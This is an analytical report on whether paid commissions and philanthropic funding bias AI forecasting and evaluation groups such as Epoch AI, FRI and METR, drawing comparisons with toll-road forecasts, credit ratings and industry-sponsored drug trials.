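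According to Steer Davies Gleave's *How accurate are toll road forecasts*, S&P's findings caused concern at the consultancy, which had never formally reviewed its own forecasts.

The AI forecasts most like traffic forecasts are those of demand for data centres and electricity. A developer seeking permission or finance for a data centre benefits from a high forecast, while its lenders benefit from an accurate one. AI forecasts that aren't tied to a single project, such as the date when machines will match human researchers, don't have such an obvious beneficiary.

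### Forecasters who gain from attention

Forecasters may also distort their work to attract attention, even if no client wants a particular answer. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists who have the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. These economists serve intensive users, who follow every forecaster's record closely, and occasional users, who go to whoever did best last time.

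A small example shows why the second kind of customer causes trouble. Suppose ten economists agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 1%. Those who turn out to be right share all the new business. If all ten forecast 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a tenth of the business, or 5% on average. One who switched to 3% would have a 30% chance of getting all of it. The economists do best by spreading out until five forecast 2%, three forecast 3% and two forecast 1%. Each then expects 10% of the business, and nobody gains by switching. Half of them are now forecasting 3% or 1%, although they all consider 2% more likely.

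In the model, forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus, and Laster and colleagues found support for this in twenty years of forecasts of American output. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual economist's, yet many economists regularly departed from it by a wide margin.

This problem affects AI forecasting groups with any kind of funding, because press coverage attracts both donors and customers. It may be worse for them than for economists. In the model, a bold forecast brings business only if it comes true, but a group that publishes a startling date for advanced AI gets coverage at once, even if the date is twenty years away. Clients who consult a group often and track its record would help to correct this, which is a point in favour of earned revenue. But they can only do so for forecasts that resolve while they are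 still customers.

### Do drug companies buy better results or test better drugs?

Medicine has by far the most data on sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

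| Outcome | Ratio of industry-sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The difference is substantial, but a sponsor can't count on a favourable result. The difference wasn't due to obviously shoddy work, since sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

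Researchers disagree about what explains the gap. The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, said that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). A company could reply that large trials are expensive and that it pays for one only when it already has good reason to think the drug works. Favourable results would then reflect the choice of drugs rather than bias among the researchers. The dispute is partly about what counts as bias, because the review includes the framing of questions and the design of a study among the ways a sponsor can influence its outcome, along with selective reporting and "spin". A company that asks only questions it expects to be answered in its favour can get true answers that are misleading when taken together.

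Choosing promising drugs might give sponsors better results, but it wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies match their own results less often. If 90% of independent studies had conclusions that matched their results, a ratio of 0.83 implies that about 75% of sponsored studies did. This finding rests on only six papers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is close to no difference.

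Reviews of existing research provide another test, because a review's sponsor doesn't choose which products go to trial. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews with funding from the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Four reviews are far too few to estimate the effect's size reliably. But the reviews all covered much the same subject, so the gap is probably due more to differences in how reviewers chose and read the evidence than to the merits of the drinks.

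The pattern varies between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts 11 earlier studies of surgery, of which five found that sponsored trials had more positive outcomes and six found no association. The degree of company involvement may also matter. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures are high partly because doctors tend to cite successful trials. The comparison includes no trials without industry money.

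For readers of commissioned AI research, the mismatch between results and conclusions is the most useful of these findings. A report's data may be sound while its summary is more favorable to the client than the data support, so comparing the two, including how certain each sounds, is a quick check. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research into language technology, notes that a company may gain when a welcome finding sounds more certain than it is, or an unwelcome one less certain. A forecaster can please a client in this way without changing the central estimate.

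### What research on AI has found so far

There is still no evidence on whether payment changes AI evaluators' findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) calls for further research into when, why and how evaluators can be swayed.

Poor disclosure will make that research difficult. Medical researchers can compare sponsored and independent trials because most trial reports declare who paid. Technology papers disclose this less often. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had authors with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the ties. Of the papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. A study that relied on these declarations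 would count many industry-linked papers as independent and so underestimate any effect of the money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether the ties changed the papers' conclusions.

Developers can report flattering scores for their own models without breaking any rule. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. A model's benchmark score depends partly on the wording of the instruction that comes with the text. The study tested a range of plausible instructions and found that most models' published scores were above the median of the scores it obtained. The developers may not have meant to mislead anyone, and may just have reported the instruction that worked best during development. An evaluator friendly to a developer could also choose a favorable instruction without breaking any rule.

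These results also suggest that forbidding AI companies to pay for evaluations could backfire. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Donors can't pay for evaluations of all the rest, so the alternative to a paid evaluator is often the developer evaluating its own model. A paid evaluator with some bias may still be stricter than the developer.

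AI companies have more say over who judges them than bond issuers do. A developer decides who gets access to its model and in what form, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access. A developer can also choose evaluators who already hold convenient views. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) stresses that industry-funded researchers can produce work that suits industry without behaving unethically.

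The crudest form of selection is "opinion shopping", in which a client approaches several experts and uses the most favourable opinion. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every AI evaluation should come with details of how the developer selected the auditor, what it paid, and the contract terms. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a favourable report was the only one or the best of several.

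*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) both propose that an AI evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, which would rule out success fees like the toll-road consultants'. The hope of another contract can have a similar effect on a group that needs one, and it is much harder to ban.

### Investors, AI companies and governments

Across these fields, whether paying clients get the conclusions they want seems to depend most on what the client will do with the answer, who selects the expert, and whether anyone finds the errors. An AI forecasting group's main kinds of client differ considerably on these points.

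| | Investor buying a private forecast | AI company buying a public evaluation | Government buying advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client wants | Accuracy, if it will act on the forecast itself | A good result that outsiders will believe | Accuracy before a decision, support after one |
| Who selects the expert | The investor | The company, which also controls access to the model | The department that needs the advice |
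| Whether errors come to light | The investor may notice, but the public rarely will | Yes for benchmark scores that others can rerun, slowly for forecasts | Mostly if the government publishes the advice |
| Closest comparison | Banks that lend to toll roads | Bond issuers | Finance ministries and transport authorities |

An investor deciding whether to buy shares in a chipmaker has no use for a flattering forecast, so of the three it has the best reason to want honest work. Epoch AI's consultations for investors are probably among its sources of earned revenue that are less likely to bias its conclusions. An investor is a riskier client if it already owns the shares and wants a forecast to show its own backers. Sponsors of the failed Australian toll roads commissioned forecasts and sold much of the equity to outside investors, so they did not bear all the losses. Before taking on an investor,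 a forecasting group could ask whether anyone else will see the report.

On this evidence, AI companies are the most worrying clients, because an evaluation is useful to them mainly when they can show it to customers, investors or regulators. The risk that they get the conclusion they want is lowest for a benchmark that other groups can run on the same model. It is higher for forecasts and for case studies of how AI helps an industry, because nobody can repeat the measurement and the author has to choose among many reasonable assumptions. Epoch AI's low score for OpenAI's o3 shows that a group can resist pressure to please an AI company, but other groups could check that test, and Epoch did not run it for a client.

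Governments are harder to classify because different parts of them want different things. BITRE cites a study of British transport planning that sorted the participants by whether they had a direct interest in avoiding over-optimism. The finance ministry had such an interest, but local transport authorities, politicians and consultancies had little or none. The consultancies usually stayed with a project through all its stages, so they earned more if it went ahead. In Australia the public sector gained from high traffic forecasts because they raised the price that bidders would pay for a road.

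A regulator that wants to know how much computing power next year's models will use has good reason to want an accurate forecast. A ministry that has already promised an AI boom and is competing with other countries for data centres has more reason to want a favourable one, like a transport authority that has a road to build. So we can infer little about what a client wants to hear from the fact that it is a public body.

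### Where reputation protects a forecast, and where it fails

Defenders of paid judgment argue that an expert's reputation is worth more than any single fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes this argument as it applies to rating agencies. Investors use an agency's ratings only while they trust them, so an agency that sold a good rating would risk its whole business for one payment. The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI, whose clients pay partly for its reputation.

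S&P's ratings changed in 1974, so reputation was not a complete safeguard. The failure may have been inside the agencies as well as between them and their clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on a single rating agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings clients paid for. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A forecasting group could have the same problem if the staff who manage client accounts also have final approval of client reports.

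Experts can also benefit from a reputation built on something other than accuracy. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency helped an audit firm win business, because the factories chose the auditors and the regulator had largely stopped relying on the reports. In Laster and colleagues' model, economists gained their reputations partly by having guessed right last time. How much an expert gains from a reputation for accuracy depends on who chooses the expert and whether they can recognise accuracy.

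The risk to their reputation should restrain AI groups most when they publish measurements. Other researchers can challenge an estimate of current chip sales or a benchmark score within weeks, and readers who find a mistake will trust the next figure less. The restraint is weaker for long-range forecasts, because mistakes take much longer to come to light, and weakest for private reports, which no outsider can criticise. Private clients may tell others about bad work, but a client that got the flattering report it wanted has no reason to complain.

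A good reputation also gives clients more reason to corrupt a group. A favourable verdict from a respected group might reassure a regulator or help to sell shares, whereas one from an evaluator known to be lenient has little value. As a forecasting group becomes more trusted, it risks more by slanting a report, but its clients also gain more from the slanted report and can afford to pay more for it.

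## Does selling research change which questions are studied and who sees the answers?

Selling research probably changes both which questions are studied and who sees the answers, though the record of AI forecasting groups shows only a mild shift in topics so far. In other fields, companies have steered research towards questions that suited them, and researchers with industry funding report far more secrecy. Epoch AI's commissioned work in 2025 covered mostly the same topics as its unpaid work. FRI keeps much of its advice to companies and governments confidential, even though nearly all its known income comes from donors.

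### True answers to a lopsided set of questions

Letting clients influence which questions are studied can mislead readers even if every finding is true. Suppose a forecasting group could study ten equally important questions but has the staff for only five, and clients will pay for four of the ten. If the group chose at random, it would study two of those four on average. If it accepts all four commissions, it can study only one of the other six. Readers will then learn a lot about the questions clients paid for and very little about the rest, and may assume that the neglected questions matter less.

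In 2018, Alice Fabbri and others published a broad review of research on how industry influences which questions are studied. They found 36 articles, on industries including tobacco, drugs, food, alcohol and mining, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Nineteen of the articles showed that companies favoured research on things they could sell. Drug companies paid for research on drugs and devices. Food companies paid for research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets.

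Seven articles used companies' internal documents, which showed that tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining companies promoted research that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. The other ten used what researchers reported about their own experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work, and researchers' opinions on whether industry should shape research agendas tended to depend on whether they accepted its money.

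In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero describes a research centre funded by five tobacco companies. Its peer-reviewed projects studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, but none focused on second-hand smoke. The centre did pay for work on second-hand smoke, but that work didn't go through peer review or appear in scientific journals, and was used in court cases. The centre's money therefore affected both which questions scientists studied and which answers they saw.

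The evidence is mixed. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero examined 121 studies of diet and obesity and found no significant difference in topics between funders, although few of the studies had industry funding. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies of universities disagree about whether industry ties skew their research. It adds that surveys may miss the effect because researchers don't always notice what influences their choices.

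Tobacco companies also had a dangerous product to defend, while many of Epoch AI's clients just want to know what will happen. Most of this research is about industry sponsorship in general, including grants and purchases, so it doesn't show that selling a report distorts a research agenda more than accepting a company's donation does.

### Which technology questions attract industry

Research on social media shows a similar pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 papers into five subjects and found that industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Research on sharing misinformation draws attention to users' behaviour, while research on platform dynamics is more likely to reveal harm caused by the product. The misinformation papers each received half as many citations as the platform papers,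 but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two subjects received similar academic attention.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people whose interests already suited them. Either way, the choice of topics is lopsided. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls this "industrial distraction" and stresses that the distracting research can be sound and even important.

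For AI, the closest evidence is about companies' own researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on testing and training models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice.

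But the universities' figure was only 6%, so commercial motives can't explain most of the neglect. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold nearly all the data on how people use their models, which makes these subjects hard for anyone else to study.

### Epoch AI's tests for accepting a client

Epoch AI asks itself six questions before it takes on a partner. Its June 2025 essay listed all but the one on editorial independence. The current list also moves the question about the partner's importance to the top.

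| Question | Would it limit drift towards clients' topics? | Can outsiders check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Will the partner make important decisions about AI? | No, it favours powerful clients | Partly, from the client's name |
| Will the project deepen understanding of AI? | Only if Epoch AI applies it strictly | No |
| Will the work be public? | No, but it limits secrecy | Yes, for projects that Epoch AI names |
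| Will Epoch AI have full editorial independence? | No, it protects conclusions | Only if Epoch AI publishes the contract |
| Can Epoch AI learn from the partner? | No | No |
| Is the price at least what consultants charge? | Somewhat, because it rules out cheap work and helps to fund other research | No, because fees are private |

Only the second question is directly about the choice of topic, and the answer depends entirely on Epoch AI's judgement. Almost anything an AI company or investor wants to know about AI would deepen somebody's understanding of it. Epoch AI also says in its description of its services that custom projects must be "aligned with our mission", but this requirement is just as broad.

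The six questions don't cover what the researchers would otherwise be doing, so a project could pass on every question and still be less valuable than the unpaid work it replaces. Epoch AI also sets no limit on the share of its time that clients can buy, and a series of reasonable decisions could gradually turn it into a consultancy.

Most of Epoch AI's money is general support, so it can refuse any particular commission and still survive. Sevilla also says that strong views about what matters led it to investigate a possible shortage of training data early. These protections would weaken if fees became a much larger part of its income.

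### What clients bought in 2025

The 2025 review by Epoch AI describes both its commissions and its other work, so it's possible to compare their subjects.

| Subject | Commissioned | Not listed as commissioned |
|---|---|---|
| What AI models can do | FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematical evaluations of two models, a software engineering benchmark, a method for combining benchmarks | A public hub for benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index |
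| Chips, computing and electricity | EPRI's power report, the analysis of chips for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Sequoia's research on reinforcement learning | Databases of data centres and computing clusters, articles on ChatGPT's energy use and how OpenAI divides its computing power |
| AI in the wider world | *AI in 2030*, the AI Index's study of AI applications | GATE, a model of how automation could affect the whole economy |

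The table leaves out consultations for the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and Bridgewater, since Epoch AI doesn't give their subjects.

The two columns overlap a great deal, which is some evidence that selling research doesn't greatly change which questions are studied. Epoch AI was tracking computing power and benchmark scores long before it had many clients. But the comparison can't show what Epoch AI would have done without clients, and clients may choose Epoch AI because it already works on the subjects they need.

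Two patterns still suggest that selling research affects which questions are studied. All five commissions from AI companies were for work on what models can do or soon will, including the benefits for science, and none was mainly about how AI affects its users or workers. Clients also had more influence on long studies than on short ones. Epoch AI published 14 reports and papers in 2025, about 30% fewer than the year before. Clients commissioned at least a fifth of them, if the count includes the power report, *AI in 2030* and the paper on combining benchmarks. Most of Epoch AI's output was 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, few of which came from known commissions.

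The same review offers the clearest case of money deciding what Epoch AI studies. It lists three investigations that Epoch AI was ready to begin "contingent on securing a funder":

- whether the cost of running a model of a given ability will keep falling as fast as it has
- whether training data will become scarce enough to slow AI progress
- how AI use is spreading in different countries, including China and India

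Each of the three projects would take about three months. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, or about $238,000 per person. At that rate, two researchers would cost roughly $120,000 for three months. Epoch AI could probably have paid for all three projects out of that year's surplus. It may have been saving the money for later years or considered other projects more important.

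A donor could have paid for any of these three investigations, so they didn't necessarily need a client. Investors would probably pay for research on the cost of running models, and AI developers for research on training data. A detailed public account of AI use in India would be valuable to many people, but it's harder to think of one client who would buy it.

### Who sees the answers

A client can keep the answer to a question private even when the question is important. Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole's *Delay and secrecy* reports that in a 2008 survey of German academics, 41% of researchers with industry sponsors faced a partial or complete ban on publishing some results, compared with 7% of those with other outside sponsors. A 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's outside funding made delay or secrecy 4.4 percentage points more likely.

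Researchers who don't mind secrecy may be more willing to take industry money, but the result held when Czarnitzki and colleagues adjusted for this selection. Their comparison is closer to the choice facing forecasting groups than most of the medical evidence is, because many of the non-industry sponsors were foundations and public agencies. But a company paying an engineering department may want secrecy to protect an invention, while an investor paying Epoch AI wants to know something before its competitors do.

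Secrecy can also distort the public record. Bero cites 19 industry-sponsored trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which were never published. Doctors who read only the published trials would have seen only part of the evidence on how well the drug worked, even if every published trial had been accurate.

Epoch AI kept its advice to ARIA and Sentinel Bio private but published the data. This is a good compromise when the data are the main product, because outsiders can draw their own conclusions and miss only Epoch AI's view of what the data meant for the client.

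Other services leave nothing for the public to examine. Epoch AI sells monthly briefings and one-hour calls in which an analyst might check a company's claims about its model. Keeping one call private does little harm. But if Epoch AI confidently described a boom in public while privately telling investors that it doubted the boom, nobody outside could discover the difference. There is no sign that it has done this.

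Under Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions*, the standard contract for these calls, Epoch AI owns the work and the client may use it only internally. The client can't quote the advice or publicly mention Epoch AI without permission, so it can't advertise only the flattering parts. Epoch AI could presumably publish its own analysis later if it left out the client's confidential information. A large client can negotiate very different terms, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath.

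### FRI's confidential influence

Confidentiality creates a bigger problem for FRI because it hides much of the evidence that its work is useful. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argued that the money should have produced tangible gains by now. FRI's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models need. FRI had also advised senior American national security officials, but couldn't share many details because of confidentiality.

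FRI's chief executive says it has mainly shared its case studies of impact with its funders and asked them to judge the value. The donors therefore know much more than anyone else about whether FRI deserves its grants. That may be enough for a donor deciding whether to renew, but a journalist or rival forecaster can't check the donor's judgement. It also makes FRI more dependent on its existing donors, because a new one would start with much less information.

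One critic suggested that FRI's advice might have made AI companies' policies worse, because its superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, but conceded that it was hard to say without more details. FRI's supporters have the same difficulty in showing that the advice helped. The chief executive gave one public example of FRI's influence. Its 2022 tournament predicted that AI systems would soon outgrow most existing benchmarks, which helped to inspire Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. The main evidence for this influence comes from Coefficient Giving itself, which is FRI's largest donor.

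FRI reported no service income on its tax returns up to 2024, so fees can't be the whole reason for this secrecy. A government agency may want confidential advice whether the agency or a foundation pays for it. FRI plans to publish some of its private research on AI and cybersecurity and says it hopes to release more case studies.

### What clients contribute besides money

Supporters of client work say it shows researchers what decision-makers need to know. Sevilla says partnerships help Epoch AI find more urgent and relevant projects. This argument is most convincing when many people face the same decision as the client. A regulator's question about computing power probably matters to other regulators too, and the answer can inform public debate. A hedge fund's question may be just as urgent, but often only because the fund wants to make a trade.

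Clients may also have expertise that researchers lack. The best example is EPRI, which works with more than 450 companies in 45 countries. Epoch AI prepared *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) for EPRI under contract, and EPRI published it in full, with links to the data and code. The paper forecasts that the largest training runs will each need more than four gigawatts by 2030, about as much as several large power stations produce. It also considers how training could be spread between distant sites and whether data centres could use less power when the grid is under strain, both practical concerns for EPRI's members.

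Epoch AI says the partnership made its work on energy more accurate. Many power companies earn more when they build more, and a high forecast helps justify building, so they aren't entirely neutral. Publishing the method gives others a chance to catch any bias. Epoch AI also wrote its own summary, giving a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts and warning that such growth might not be feasible.

EPRI's commission probably didn't divert Epoch AI very far, since electricity was already one of the four constraints in Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling. Epoch AI has continued to publish on the subject in *AI energy use*, which includes a public guide from July 2026 and a finding from September that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A client's expertise benefits the public most when researchers can reuse it in open work like this.

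Epoch AI's standard consultation terms both help and hinder such learning. Its staff may reuse general ideas they remember from a consultation if they don't identify the client. But clients must not reveal unpublished information that could move a company's share price. That rule is sensible for a group that owns AI shares, though it excludes some of the most valuable information a listed technology company has.

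Some client work also produces tools that anyone can use. Google DeepMind commissioned a method for comparing models evaluated on different tests, and Epoch AI then used it to launch its public Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind uses the method to understand its unreleased models, while the AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, used the index to estimate how fast AI software is improving. The arrangement served the public well if no donor would have paid for the method; otherwise, the main gain was that the donor's money could go elsewhere.

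### The cost in staff time

Researchers can't do public research while they are serving a client. Suppose two of them spend three months on a private report, at the $120,000 estimated above, instead of on public research funded by a general support grant. The client's fee covers the cost of the report, so $120,000 of the grant is freed. The group can use that money, plus any profit from the client, to replace the lost research.

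If replacing it costs the same as the original would have, the group breaks even without any profit. But it may have to recruit and train new people, and clients often want its most experienced staff. Let C be the cost of the client's project, and R the cost of replacing the public research as a multiple of what it would originally have cost. Let v be the share of the project that produces public research the group wanted to do anyway. Then:

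Break-even fee = R × (1 − v) × C

| Cost of replacing the research | Fee needed if the report is entirely private | Profit margin | Fee needed if half the project is useful public research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | $120,000 | 0% | $60,000 |
| 1.5 times the original | $180,000 | 33% | $90,000 |
| Twice the original | $240,000 | 50% | $120,000 |

The price a group should accept therefore depends heavily on how much of the report will be public. If replacing the research costs twice as much as the original, the group needs a 50% margin on an entirely private report but no profit on a half-public one. At a 20% margin, revenue from a private report covers the research it displaces only if the replacement costs no more than 1.25 times the original. Epoch AI doesn't publish its margins. It uses consultants' prices as a minimum, but those prices don't reflect the value of the research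 it gives up.

If a group hires extra people for client work and they take little of its senior researchers' time, the work displaces little research and almost any profit is a gain. *What's the price of academic consulting?* notes earlier findings that consulting may reduce academics' research output, but reports more mixed results among academics in Germany. The type of work probably matters too. A three-month report can be planned around other projects, but a retainer that promises answers within 24 hours may take more research time than the client pays for, because staff have to stop what they're doing whenever a question arrives.

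## Does philanthropic money leave a forecasting group freer?

Philanthropic money has left Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) free to publish views disliked by many people in the circle of their main donor, Coefficient Giving, which has kept funding both groups. But the money hasn't made either group secure. Coefficient Giving cares a great deal about how fast AI advances, gets most of its money from one foundation, and closed its forecasting programme in 2026 after two years. METR has raised large sums from many donors and takes no money from AI companies, but those companies still decide which of their unreleased models it can test.

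### What the donor wants to know

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes how he stopped expecting AI progress to slow down. He cites Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and FRI's finding that new models reached benchmarks sooner than most superforecasters and experts had predicted. His organisation's grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

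A donor that plans its spending around these numbers needs them to be right, but it would find some answers more comfortable than others. If Epoch AI reported that progress had stalled, Coefficient Giving would have to ask whether it had expanded its AI grants too quickly. Berger notes that extrapolating from recent trends can drive bubbles. Nothing suggests that he has asked anyone for a particular result, but staff at Epoch AI and FRI can see from the letter which of their findings impressed him.

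Coefficient Giving has no single official view of how dangerous AI is. One member of its AI policy staff has written, in a personal capacity, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, but was less certain after taking other people's opinions into account. Berger came to the subject as a sceptic. So a researcher who wanted to please the donor would have to guess which official's view mattered, though a forecast of very slow progress and negligible risk would probably disappoint most of them.

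Berger also wants his staff to take more responsibility for solving whole problems, instead of just choosing the best applications. He warns that funders who do this can start treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". If that happened to a forecasting group, its grants would resemble client work, even if they were still called general support.

The donors may have a financial stake in AI too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Coefficient Giving's largest funder, depend heavily on AI. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but thought the chance might be higher. Stan estimated that $40 billion a year in philanthropy depended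 on two AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since listed.

A crash would therefore leave Epoch AI's donors with less to give, lead its AI clients to cut their budgets, and lower the value of its own AI shares. Having both donors and clients protects Epoch AI if it quarrels with one of them, but much less if the industry it studies collapses. Neither donors nor clients would welcome forecasts of a crash.

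### The donor behind the donor

Epoch AI and FRI depend on Coefficient Giving, which depends on Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For years Good Ventures approved almost every grant that Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) recommended, but in 2024 it stopped funding several areas. A grantee in one of those areas could satisfy the officials who assessed its work and still lose its main source of money.

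The work that Good Ventures declined to fund included some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. The AI policy staff member quoted above said that the boundaries were fuzzy, that other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that founders would still avoid subjects that the largest donor disliked. The critic also argued that the advisers' judgement might suffer, because they risk losing a foundation's trust if they keep recommending grants it dislikes.

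The two also disagreed about how much Good Ventures still mattered. The critic put its share of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more, and the official rejected that figure. Coefficient Giving has since reported that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. It said more than $200 million of that came from other donors, over twice as much as the year before. Those figures imply that other donors' share rose from roughly 15% to 20%, and that Good Ventures still supplies about four-fifths of the money. The critic seems to have overstated the dependence, though the estimate left out gifts that other donors would have made anyway.

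Neither Epoch AI nor FRI seems to have lost a grant because of the 2024 withdrawal. But the withdrawal showed that their funding depends on a foundation's decisions as well as those of Coefficient Giving's programme staff. A forecasting group can influence the staff directly by sending them its reports and answering their questions, but it has much less opportunity to persuade a foundation that has decided a subject isn't worth the trouble.

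### A forecasting programme that lasted two years

Open Philanthropy had made forecasting grants since 2015, and in February 2024 it made forecasting a separate grantmaking area (Tereick, 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*). Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* later counted 31 grants worth more than $44 million, with FRI and Metaculus among the recipients. Around the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals for projects using AI to improve forecasts.

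On 30 March 2026 the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, became inactive. Coefficient Giving says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as the one for AI, so forecasting groups must now compete with the other work those funds support. One observer welcomed this because forecasting grants would have to meet the same standards as other grants.

The fund gave $15.9 million in 2025, according to a figure that circulated after it closed. If that includes the three-year award that FRI received in February 2025, FRI alone got nearly two-thirds of it. The award should last until early 2028. After that, FRI will probably have to make its case to officials whose main concern is AI, because the programme that specialised in forecasting will no longer exist.

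This could change what FRI studies. Its chief executive says most of its funding has already gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting, so it should fit an AI fund well. But FRI's 2022 tournament also covered other threats to humanity, and its methods would work for subjects unrelated to AI. FRI may now struggle to find a sponsor inside Coefficient Giving for a proposal on one of those subjects. Epoch AI is in an easier position because all its work is about AI. It received a grant for its data centre tracker in the month the Forecasting Fund closed.

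### Who sits on Epoch AI's board

Epoch AI got its own board when it left its fiscal sponsor in early 2025, and a year later the board had four members. Two of them run the organisation, Jaime Sevilla as director and María de la Lama as chief operating officer (Epoch AI, *María de la Lama*). The other two, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, used to work for the main donor. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists all four together.

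When Epoch AI announced its launch, it named Davidson as an adviser from Open Philanthropy and described the donor as a close collaborator. Davidson now studies AI risks at Forethought, a research organisation. Cotra works for METR, which commissioned a benchmark from Epoch AI in 2025. Davidson and Cotra both left Coefficient Giving in 2025, the year Epoch AI set up its board, so one or both may have sat on the board while working for the donor, but the published dates don't show whether either did.

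These appointments could simply reflect a shortage of experts. When Epoch AI started, few people had studied how quickly AI might develop, and Open Philanthropy employed several of them. A board without that expertise might be worse at spotting weak research. Former employees also don't take orders from the donor, and may be more willing than most people to disagree with it.

But if the board had to consider a dispute with Coefficient Giving, all four members would have some connection to the donor. Davidson and Cotra used to work for it, and its grants cover most of the organisation's costs, including Sevilla's and de la Lama's pay. These connections would be a problem under METR's reasonable-outsider test, even if all four members voted honestly.

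Bak-Coleman finds similar links across the organisations that evaluate AI. Page Hedley, for example, co-founded FRI and now runs Guidelight, which belongs to a forum of AI evaluators. Hedley has also been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Such moves are normal in a small field, and people who have worked on several sides of it often understand it best. But the moves also mean that a researcher who annoys a donor may be annoying a future employer, and the people best placed to criticise a group may be friends of those who run it.

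### The Mechanize dispute

In April 2025 several of Epoch AI's staff left to start Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. It aims to make full automation of the economy possible as soon as it can. The founders were Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had been Epoch AI's associate director, though Epoch AI says four of its staff left for the company. Epoch AI reposted the announcement and wished them luck.

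Many effective altruists were angry because they thought money meant to make AI safer had paid to train people who were now trying to speed up its development. Some thought Epoch AI should have told its donors more clearly what its staff believed. Others answered that Epoch had never presented itself as a safety organisation, and that Barnett had been open about his doubts for years.

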